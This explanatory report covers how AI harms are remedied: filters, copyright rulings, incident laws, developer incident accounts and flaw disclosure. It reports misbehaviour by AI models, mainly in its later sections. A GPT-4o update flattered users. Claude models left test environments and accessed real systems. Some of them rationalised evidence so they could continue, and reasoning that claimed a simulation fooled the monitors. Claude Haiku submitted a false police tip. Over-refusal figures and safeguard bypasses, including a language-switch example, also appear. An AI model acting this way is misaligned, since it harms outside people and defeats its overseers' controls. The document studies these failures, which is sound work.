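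The case has also produced a dispute about how to measure a safeguard. The publishers handed over nearly 5,000 pairs of prompts and outputs on which their pleadings relied, but claimed legal privilege over the unused pairs, which Anthropic also wanted, according to a summary on Midpage. The unused pairs may well include refusals, and without them nobody can calculate how often the lawyers' attempts succeeded. The court had separately ordered a statistically significant sample of Claude's outputs relating to song lyrics. A random sample can be used to estimate how often ordinary users receive lyrics, but it may contain few determined attempts to get around the filter. The lawyers' prompts include such attempts but can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users receive lyrics. An investigator would need both sets of data to find out whether a fix worked.

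Judge Lee has not yet decided whether Anthropic's copying was fair use, as far as public reports show. At another hearing on 30 October, she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Five days later, a judge dismissed a second lawsuit by music publishers, over more than 20,000 songs, but allowed them to amend it (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

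### Does the model contain a copy?

The remedy a court can order depends partly on where it finds the infringement. A good filter may be enough if only the output infringes, but if the weights themselves contain an unlawful copy, the company is still infringing even when the filter works perfectly. Two European courts reached opposite conclusions within a week on whether a model's weights contain such a copy.

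On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court in Munich ruled largely in favour of GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. GEMA had sued two OpenAI companies because ChatGPT reproduced lyrics by nine well-known German authors, largely word for word, in response to simple requests (Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025)). The court held that the model reproduced the lyrics, in the legal sense, both when it memorised them and when it delivered them to users. EU law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining (analysing them by computer). Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (2025) explains that this exception covered the preparation of the training data but not the training itself.

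The court's reasoning is consistent with the arithmetic above. According to a summary on Mondaq, the tokens of the memorised lyrics often had probabilities close to 100%, and the court decided that storing text this way served no analytical purpose.

In the London case, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court accepted on 4 November 2025 that an "infringing copy" can be intangible, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one. The judge wrote that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted by Canadian copyright lawyer Barry Sookman, 2025). She considered it irrelevant that Stability had copied pictures to train the model. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself by the end of the trial. It had also dropped its complaint about particular outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them, so the court did not rule on those outputs.

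These decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the facts differed. The model in the German case produced complete lyrics on request, while the English judge found that the model before her had learned patterns from pictures without storing them. A model can memorise one famous song and retain nothing recognisable of a million obscure photographs. The two approaches would still produce different results for a downloadable model that had memorised a text. Under the Munich court's approach, everyone who hosts the file may be copying the text, even if nobody ever prompts the model to produce it.

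It is less clear how much OpenAI has to change. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court recognised that removing training data from a finished model is hard, but still required the company to prevent further infringement. The law firm suggests combining filters, internal rules, licences and retraining for later versions. The order also forbids storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. OpenAI could perhaps comply with that part by running the models on servers outside Germany, without changing the weights.

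Both rulings are under appeal, the Munich one before the city's Higher Regional Court. Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the Munich judges stretched the idea of reproduction to cover an accidental side effect of training. The London judge allowed Getty to appeal, and Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*). The same month, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested in a case about news articles that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini model, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion does not bind the court, but if the court follows it, companies would have to control outputs whether or not a model's weights count as a copy.

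### Characters in Sora 2

OpenAI changed its policy on fictional characters without a court order. It launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. At first, copyright owners had to ask OpenAI to exclude their characters, and users quickly filled the app with clips of SpongeBob and Pokémon. On 3 October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that owners would get more detailed control, similar to the opt-in system the app already used for real people's faces. He warned that some forbidden videos would still get through.

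Under the original policy, an owner had to know about Sora and act before users did, which is easier for a film studio than for the author of a webcomic. An opt-in system protects owners who do nothing, but OpenAI then has to recognise the characters of people who have never contacted it. This is much harder than blocking a list of names, because a user can describe a yellow sponge in square trousers without naming him. Bogen and colleagues also warn that a technique for suppressing one image of Mickey Mouse may fail on another image of him, let alone on other Disney characters.

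The law makes the boundary even harder to program. The Mickey Mouse of the 1928 film *Steamboat Willie* entered the public domain in the United States in 2024, but some later versions are still protected there. A filter on the name would block the 1928 version along with the protected ones. A parody may also be lawful even when a plain copy is not.

One commercial advantage of suppression in this case was that OpenAI could reverse it. In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora. If OpenAI had retrained the model without those characters, it would have had to train it on them again.

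### False claims about real people

The Munich court upheld most of GEMA's copyright claims but rejected the complaint that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. Getting a false statement corrected has proved harder than getting a real text suppressed, because a false statement has no original to compare it with.

OpenAI's bluntest solution was to make ChatGPT break off with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. Users discovered this in late November 2024 through the name "David Mayer". The few other names affected included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted over bribery that he had actually exposed, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom it had invented a sexual harassment allegation. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's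 name by mistake, and restored it.

This filter stopped the false claims by blocking every claim about the people named, so ChatGPT could no longer describe Hood as a whistleblower or a mayor either. Anyone who shared one of the names lost ChatGPT's help with a biography or a job application. A website owner could also have stopped ChatGPT from summarising a page by hiding one of the names in it. Because OpenAI had not announced the list, people affected by it could not tell whether the cause was a complaint, a threat of court action or a software error.

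noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, had already complained about this choice between everything and nothing. In April 2024 it took up the case of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block it only by blocking other information about the person as well. European data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, and Feng, in *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, gives invented statements by AI models as an example of a possible violation.

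noyb's second complaint, in March 2025, was more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison, and it mixed this with correct details about his home town and family. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT had begun to search the web for information about people and no longer called him a murderer. noyb still wanted the false information deleted, arguing that it might remain inside the model. His case shows why the distinction between removal and suppression matters to the person affected. The search function probably did more for his reputation than unlearning would have, but it gave him no assurance that the claim would not come back when the search found nothing or a user switched it off.

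At the end of October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google that Gemma, its family of open-weight models, had answered a question about her by inventing a sexual misconduct allegation, with links that did not support it. Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models, and said it had never intended Gemma as a source of facts for consumers. Developers could still use the model through Google's programming interface, and anyone who had downloaded it still had it. The removal made casual users less likely to see the claim, but it did not make Gemma less likely to produce it. A senator got this response with one letter, while Holmen needed a campaign group to take his complaint to a regulator.

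Feng proposes treating companies that offer generative AI systems similarly to search engines, which under German law can become responsible for a defamatory autocomplete suggestion once the person concerned has reported it. This approach does not depend on influence. After a notice from the person affected or a trusted third party, the company would have to prevent the system from generating the same infringement again. Riskier applications might need monitoring without a notice. A developer that only supplies the underlying model to other businesses, or publishes its weights, would have no duty to filter outputs.

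This division of work is sensible because only the company running the chatbot can install a filter. It also allows a narrower fix than banning Holmen's name, since the company could block only answers that accuse him of killing someone. But the company would need to keep a sensitive register of false accusations about named people, and the filter would have to recognise the accusation in any wording or language.

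The proposal also shares the problems of copyright notices. Holmen found the false claim only because he asked about himself, and he could not have seen it in a stranger's private chat. A politician could also report a real conviction as invented. Checking the report takes more effort than adding a filter, so the company has an incentive to suppress the true statement too. ChatGPT would then leave the conviction out of its answers, and users would not know that anything was missing.

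### What a filter stops by mistake

Filters on chatbots have the same trouble with false alarms as the tests for abusive LoRAs, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that 0.1% of requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of these but wrongly stops 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it stops 950 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones. The harmful share of what it stops is:

950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

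The next table keeps the first two assumptions and changes only the rate of wrongful stops.

| Harmless requests wrongly stopped | Number per million requests | Harmful share of everything stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.38% | About 3,800 | 20% |
| 0.05% | About 500 | 66% |

The lower two rates come from measurements. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested filters against requests for help with dangerous weapons, mainly chemical and biological. The filters cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4% and increased refusals in a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that lowered the refusal rate on ordinary traffic to 0.05%.

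That is a large improvement on earlier safeguards. Meta's Llama 2 refused outright 38% of the questions in *XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2023), a test made of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The figures are not directly comparable, because such questions are rare in ordinary traffic. A filter can refuse very few requests overall and still block most people in a small group, such as toxicologists or, for a lyrics filter, singers who want to check their own words.

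Nobody seems to have published equivalent figures for filters on lyrics, characters or names. They could be better or worse. Requests for lyrics are probably much more common than requests for weapons, and a filter's flags are more often correct when a higher share of requests is harmful. If 1% of requests were harmful, about half of those flagged by the filter in the first row would be harmful. But researchers agree fairly well on what counts as help with a chemical weapon, whereas the judge in the Concord case is still trying to establish which categories of lyrics are in dispute.

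The harm from a mistaken block also varies. A user who can't get a song's lyrics from Claude can find them on a licensed website in seconds. A novelist whose character shares a blocked name has no easy substitute, and a reader who gets an incomplete answer about a politician may never look for a fuller one.

It is unclear who could appeal. When a model refuses a request, the user has no removed item to name in a counter-notice and usually no right to an explanation. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users reasons and a complaints procedure when a platform removes their material, but this probably does not cover refusals. Feng argues that the Act's protection for hosts does not apply directly to generative AI, because the user did not provide the output for storage. The same argument seems to exclude refused outputs from the complaints procedure.

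In practice, people appeal a refusal by rewording the request. A nurse who is refused an answer about a lethal dose may add that she works on a poisons ward, and the model may then answer. Someone with worse intentions can type the same sentence, and the two requests will look identical in the company's logs. An engineer who treats every successful rewording as a flaw in the filter, and fixes it, will remove the only appeal most users have.

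## Incident reporting laws and developers' own incident reports

A company that runs a chatbot can search millions of conversations and test records for signs of harm, while the person harmed usually knows about one case at most. Incident reporting laws are meant to get some of the company's knowledge to the government. The developer reports an event, such as an injury or a loss of control, so the laws can apply even when there is no image or post to remove.

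### What the laws require

California and New York have almost the same definitions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York rewrote its law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's but kept a much shorter deadline, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

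The EU's AI Act has a separate reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how their developers can comply.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
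| Trigger | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four | "Serious incidents", including serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights law |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay" in the Act, 2 to 15 days in the code |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline |
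| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 | No duty to publish individual reports |
| Duty to fix the fault | None specific to the incident | None specific to the incident | Must report possible corrective measures, with a separate duty to reduce systemic risks |
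| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under both state laws, a critical safety incident is one of four events:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
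3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk involves the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

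Neither state requires the developer to repair the fault or tell the people harmed. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have an indirect duty, because they must publish a safety framework that covers how they respond to critical safety incidents, and can be fined for not following it. A company whose framework promised to retest a model after every incident would have to do so, but it does not have to make that promise. The penalties in both states apply only to these large developers, so a smaller one that trained a big enough model would have to report incidents but would face no fine under these laws for not reporting them.

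Members of the public can also report incidents to either state, but they must explain why the event qualifies. Officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

### The Grok episode under each definition

SB 53 was in force when Grok digitally undressed people on X in January 2026, but it almost certainly did not require xAI to report the incident. Nobody stole the model's weights or lost control of it in any ordinary sense, and there is no suggestion that Grok deceived xAI. Under the second trigger, a lawyer could argue that more than 50 people suffered serious psychological injury, but the model must also have done one of several listed things. Producing sexual images is not on that list, and a user had requested each image. Lowering the threshold from 50 people to one would therefore have made no difference.

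The outcome would be the same under the RAISE Act if a similar episode happened next year. Coverage under both laws also depends on the computing used to train each model, so a company's image generator could fall outside them even if its language model is covered.

xAI probably had to file a report under the EU's definition of a serious incident, if the model behind the images counted as one with systemic risk. The definition covers infringements of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection law. It also covers serious harm to a person's health, which includes mental health under the EU's code of practice. Neither kind of incident requires a minimum number of victims. xAI had signed the code's safety and security chapter, which allows 15 days to report such incidents.

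Even so, the report would have come late. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh says she complained to X around 2 January. If xAI had recognised an incident that day, its report would have been due by 17 January, three days after X announced its main restrictions. The Commission could not yet fine anyone under these rules, because its enforcement powers began in August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. The report would have been confidential, so the women in the pictures would not have known whether xAI had filed one.

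| Duty | Would it have required a report about Grok? |
| --- | --- |
| SB 53 | No |
| RAISE Act | No, even if it had been in force |
| EU AI Act and code | Probably, if the model qualified |
| US law on reporting CSAM | Yes, for apparent CSAM that the company knew about |

### What a high threshold leaves out

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion do not apply to every trigger. One injury is enough for a report if a model is out of control, and deception of the developer counts even if nobody is hurt. But the range of events that count is still very narrow. Suppose thieves copied a model's weights and used the model to empty thousands of bank accounts. SB 53 would not require a report unless somebody was injured or the losses from a single incident passed $1 billion. (A separate part of SB 53, on whistleblowers, does count stolen weights that cause a loss of property, but that definition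 does not extend the developer's duty to report.)

The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up one person at a time. A chatbot that gave a thousand people dangerous medical advice in separate conversations might injure more than 50 of them, but probably not in a single incident.

One argument for lower thresholds is that officials cannot learn much from events that almost never happen. If there is a 1% chance each year of an incident large enough to qualify, the chance of receiving no such report in ten years is:

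0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

Ten years without an incident report would not show whether developers had been careful or lucky. SB 53's findings state that reporting should keep authorities informed of "emerging risks", which would show up first in smaller incidents and near misses.

New York's original text was broader. According to a summary in the National Law Review, its triggers included the theft or escape of weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a model. An event had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but it was reportable even if nobody had been hurt. The legislature repealed this version and adopted California's definitions.

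One argument against lower thresholds is that they would produce too many reports. A company that faces a $1 million penalty for failing to report an incident, and none for an unnecessary report, will report whenever it is in doubt, much as online services remove content when in doubt. Incident reports also describe weaknesses that attackers could use, so an office that collects thousands of them becomes a target. In addition, a threshold such as "increased risk" is harder to apply than a number of deaths.

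A reporting duty can also discourage a company from looking for incidents. California's deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident. New York's can start earlier, when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that one occurred, but a company that never searches its records does not learn those facts either. A thorough search can create more legal trouble when the threshold is lower.

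I think the arguments for lower thresholds are stronger, provided that near misses and deaths go through different procedures. American aviation has a separate, confidential system for safety reports, run by NASA instead of the aviation regulator. Pilots who report promptly are generally protected from penalties for unintentional violations. A similar system for AI could accept short reports of failed controls every few months and keep the 72-hour deadline for serious harm. The 72-hour report could still have few fields, because a company rarely understands the cause of an incident after three days.

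### A duty triggered by an image

US law on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), by contrast, sets no minimum number of victims for reporting. An online service that learns of apparent CSAM, even a single image, must report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children receives the reports and passes them to the police.

The reporting duty is easy to apply when there is a picture, because a moderator only has to recognise what it appears to show. But the report concerns the picture and the account connected with it. The law does not require the company to explain how a model produced the picture, or to show that the model can no longer do so.

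The centre counted about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the total for 2025 had passed a million, and that most of these reports came from Amazon, which had scanned material it collected to train AI models. Amazon said it removed what it found before training.

Most of the increase therefore came from a company finding suspected abuse images in scraped data, not from users generating new ones. Reports labeled "AI-related" can cover both, as well as users uploading old abuse images to a chatbot or typing requests that it refuses. Amazon also said it set its scanning to flag too much rather than too little, so some of the reports were presumably false alarms.

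The centre told Bloomberg that it could not act on Amazon's reports because they did not show where the material came from. If that was true of all Amazon's reports, investigators could use only a minority of the million. Oregon alleges that investigators could initially use less than a tenth of xAI's reports, which suggests a similar problem, though those reports were not limited to images that Grok generated. I know of no figure for how many AI-related reports from all companies led to an investigation.

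The reports are poor partly because federal law requires a service to file them but largely lets it decide which facts to include. A company can therefore meet its duty with a report that nobody can use. Requiring a few fields would help, such as whether the image was found in training data, uploaded by a user or generated by the company's own model. Police could then send reports of generated images to someone who could look into what was wrong with the model.

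### A flattering update to GPT-4o

Companies have also published accounts of model behaviour that no law required them to report. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively and praised bad ideas. OpenAI later wrote that it could also validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. Deleting individual answers would not have fixed the problem, because the model showed this tendency across millions of private conversations.

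OpenAI noticed the problem through users' complaints and its own monitoring over the first weekend. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI could do this because GPT-4o ran on its own servers.

OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 2 May in a post called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The company thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

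Before release, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small group of users both looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery. The trial had much the same weakness as the training signal, because users who enjoy flattery will seem satisfied. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

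OpenAI restored the old model and promised to treat faults of behaviour as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgment. It also promised to add tests for flattery. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the main version scored 0.052 on its measure of flattery, against 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself. The test compared GPT-5 with a later GPT-4o, not the withdrawn April update, so the scores do not show how bad that update was.

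OpenAI's account focuses on one update and how the company came to approve it. It does not describe a search of past conversations for people who had acted on the model's encouragement, and such a search would have raised serious privacy questions. Restoring the previous version also removed the update's improvements, which included work on memory and more recent information. Users lost these only temporarily, though, and a filter that blocked praise would have deprived them of more.

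### Claude's actions on outside systems

Anthropic's 2026 reports describe a different kind of harm, in which the model acted on other people's computers. They also describe in unusual detail what the company did afterwards.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

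The tests were exercises in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left the connection open. In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it about an hour later. (That was a takedown in the ordinary sense, and it worked, but it did nothing about the credentials the model had already obtained.)

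The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed anything, so a complaint procedure would not have helped them. Similarly, Arve Hjalmar Holmen could not complain about a false murder claim until he happened to ask ChatGPT about himself.

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company discovered it while preparing records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, in a set of test runs with internet access that the search had overlooked. Anthropic reported in September that it had then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

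Finding all four incidents is encouraging but weak evidence that the search would catch everything. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Using Claude as the reviewer also carries a particular risk. Anthropic separately tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

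In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the company took this largely at face value. Anthropic withdrew its initial judgment six weeks later, after researchers had rerun the models from points within the original runs with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing a narrow task.

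A developer that had filed within 72 hours would have blamed a configuration error, which is a good argument against relying on early reports. SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow a company to amend its report when it learns more but do not require it to. The EU code is better here because it calls for an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

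**The remedies addressed both explanations.** Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it then moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation and built a classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test environment before they run. Under its new rules, outside testers should tell the model which systems are off limits, check that the exercise can be solved, and watch the run as it happens.

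The same post discusses training as a possible deeper cause, since models learn to cheat when a flawed training exercise rewards them for it. In April, before it knew about the incidents, Anthropic had frozen changes to its exercises for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for various problems. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, a common failure when software produces more flags than people can check. Anthropic later deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises, which then behaved worse in simulations of similar incidents. The experiment shows that such training can produce harmful behaviour, but the September investigation found no single root cause for the actual incidents.

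In a simulated retest of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated, which was true in the retest, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. Its new blocking classifier reliably caught the original behaviour, so for now protection depends more on the classifier than on the model itself.

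Britain's AI Security Institute found another case in its own testing of Mythos 5, which it had given internet access deliberately rather than through a misconfiguration. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and some affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. It also replayed the scenario and reported in October that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. As with Anthropic's retest, the improvement may not carry over to situations where the models don't suspect a test.

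Based on the published facts, none of these incidents appears to have met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody was injured, the losses were far below $1 billion, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence from the company in the four cases it had searched for. New York's original wording might well have covered them, because a control had clearly failed. The year's most informative incident reports were therefore voluntary, and a less candid developer could legally have published nothing.

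### A false tip to the police

The next incident did far less damage, but the organisation affected did not hear about it for almost twelve weeks. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved killing. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a police form for witnesses. Anthropic's instructions told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's explanation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

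The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective followed it up. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and published its account two days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

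| Event | Happened | Found by the developer | Those affected told | Published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update | 25 April 2025 | By 27 April | Users saw it themselves | 29 April |
| First three Claude incidents | From April 2026 | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Fourth Claude incident | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

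The tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and another nine passed before Anthropic told the police. A 72-hour reporting deadline that covered such incidents would have cut the nine days to three. Only better monitoring would have shortened the 72 days, and none of the laws sets a deadline for discovering an incident.

A company searching its records for one kind of failure can easily miss another. Anthropic had announced its search of 481 million transcripts almost three weeks before it found the tip. The search may not have included that test, or may not have been designed to detect a polite message on a web form. Anthropic was looking for cases as severe as the break-ins, and a false tip would have ranked well below them.

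Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the false tip with other cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data, or got past limits in one of its own tools. Some cases involved federal, state or local government websites. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House. Mae Anderson's Associated Press story, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), adds that a Claude model submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

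It is fair to call the outcome "minimal", but that was partly luck. If the spam filter had let the tip through, a detective might have spent days looking for a nonexistent witness, or a family might have heard that there was a new lead. An incident definition based on actual harm would exclude this case because the filter blocked the tip.

The immediate cause was a gap in the instructions, which did not forbid form submissions. Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. This blunt measure presumably stopped some useful tests, but it is probably the right choice for a while, because adding form submissions to the forbidden list would not close the next gap, which will be in some other instruction. Confirming that the monitoring works would not show that Claude had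 become any less likely to send the form.

Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police identified themselves. Without their statement, outsiders would have known that a police department had received a false tip, but not which department to ask about the consequences.

### Common formats and public databases

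Each of these accounts has its own format, so it is hard to count incidents across companies or compare their causes. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. Its 29 criteria, only some of them mandatory, cover details such as the date, the type and severity of the harm, the people affected, and the system and task involved.

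The OECD also distinguishes an incident, in which an AI system has led to harm, from a hazard, in which it plausibly could. This would let officials record near misses like the Philadelphia tip without treating them as disasters. The OECD's definition of harm includes violations of human rights, so the Grok images would count as an incident however few people they showed. The framework helps officials combine reports they already receive, but it is voluntary and cannot require developers to submit any.

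Public databases collect incidents whether or not developers report them. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, where editors group press reports about the same event into one entry. The OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents in news articles. Both can include harms that state law does not cover. Anyone can read them, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt incident reports from public records requests.

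Incident databases depend mostly on press reports, so they could list the Philadelphia tip in October but not in July. They probably overrepresent events in English-speaking countries and events involving famous companies. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before, but journalists were also writing more about AI. The number of entries is also a poor measure of harm, since one entry can cover three million images and another a single wrong answer.

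The databases are more useful for finding precedents than for measuring trends. A developer about to release an image editor could look up earlier cases of people using such tools to digitally undress strangers, and would then struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The developer usually could not learn from the databases whether the earlier company's fix worked, because newspapers report the failure and the promised fix but seldom test it a few months later.

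## Flaw reports from outside researchers and users

Incident reports come from the developer and usually follow an event. An outsider may notice the underlying flaw earlier, for example that an image editor makes edits its rules prohibit when the request is in Norwegian, but often has no obvious place to report it. Software companies have handled such reports from outsiders for about thirty years, and most proposals for AI borrow from their procedure.

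### Coordinated disclosure in software

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a software fault reports it privately to whoever maintains the software. The maintainer confirms and repairs the fault and releases a new version, and the details become public at about the same time. The fault also gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies it in a public list so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same problem. If a fault affects several companies, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all and help them agree on a publication date.

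Early publication of a flaw would help attackers, but the prospect of publication pressures slow companies. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that disclosure greatly speeds up repairs.

*Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), by curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg, gives a typical example. curl is a free program that many apps and devices use to move data over the internet. After someone reported a serious flaw in it, Stenberg published the flaw's CVE number and moved the next release up to 14 October, but kept the details secret until then. He planned to warn operating-system distributors and paying customers early.

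Unlike takedown, this procedure fixes the source of the harm. The maintainer changes the code, which removes the fault from every copy that people update.

### A standard form for AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre of MIT and many co-authors, proposes a similar arrangement for AI. It calls for a standard report form, legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith, and a way to report a shared flaw to every affected developer. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on its competitors' models, and companies rarely share such reports with each other.

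FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool, implements both the form and the distribution. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The systems had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three accepted anonymous reports. Most collected the model's name but not its version or how the person had accessed it, although a developer needs both to find the fault. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

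People who report flaws wanted a short form, while the companies receiving them wanted a detailed one. FLARE-AI requires only six fields but has up to thirty, and three yes-or-no questions at the start determine which ones appear:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve real or synthetic CSAM?

Suppose a photographer in Oslo tests an editing app called FotoFix on pictures of herself. It refuses to undress her when she asks in English but complies when she asks in Norwegian. The app and the numbers are invented, but her report might look like this:

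| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Reporter | Anonymous, with a forwarding address |
| System | FotoFix 3.2, phone app, used in Norway |
| Harm so far | None known |
| Useful to someone with bad intent | Yes |
| CSAM | No |
| Description | Removes clothing from photographs of a real person if the request is in Norwegian |
| Expected behaviour | Refusal in any language, as the app's own rules promise |
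| People affected | Anyone whose photograph a user has |
| Severity | High for the person pictured, and high for society if many people use it |
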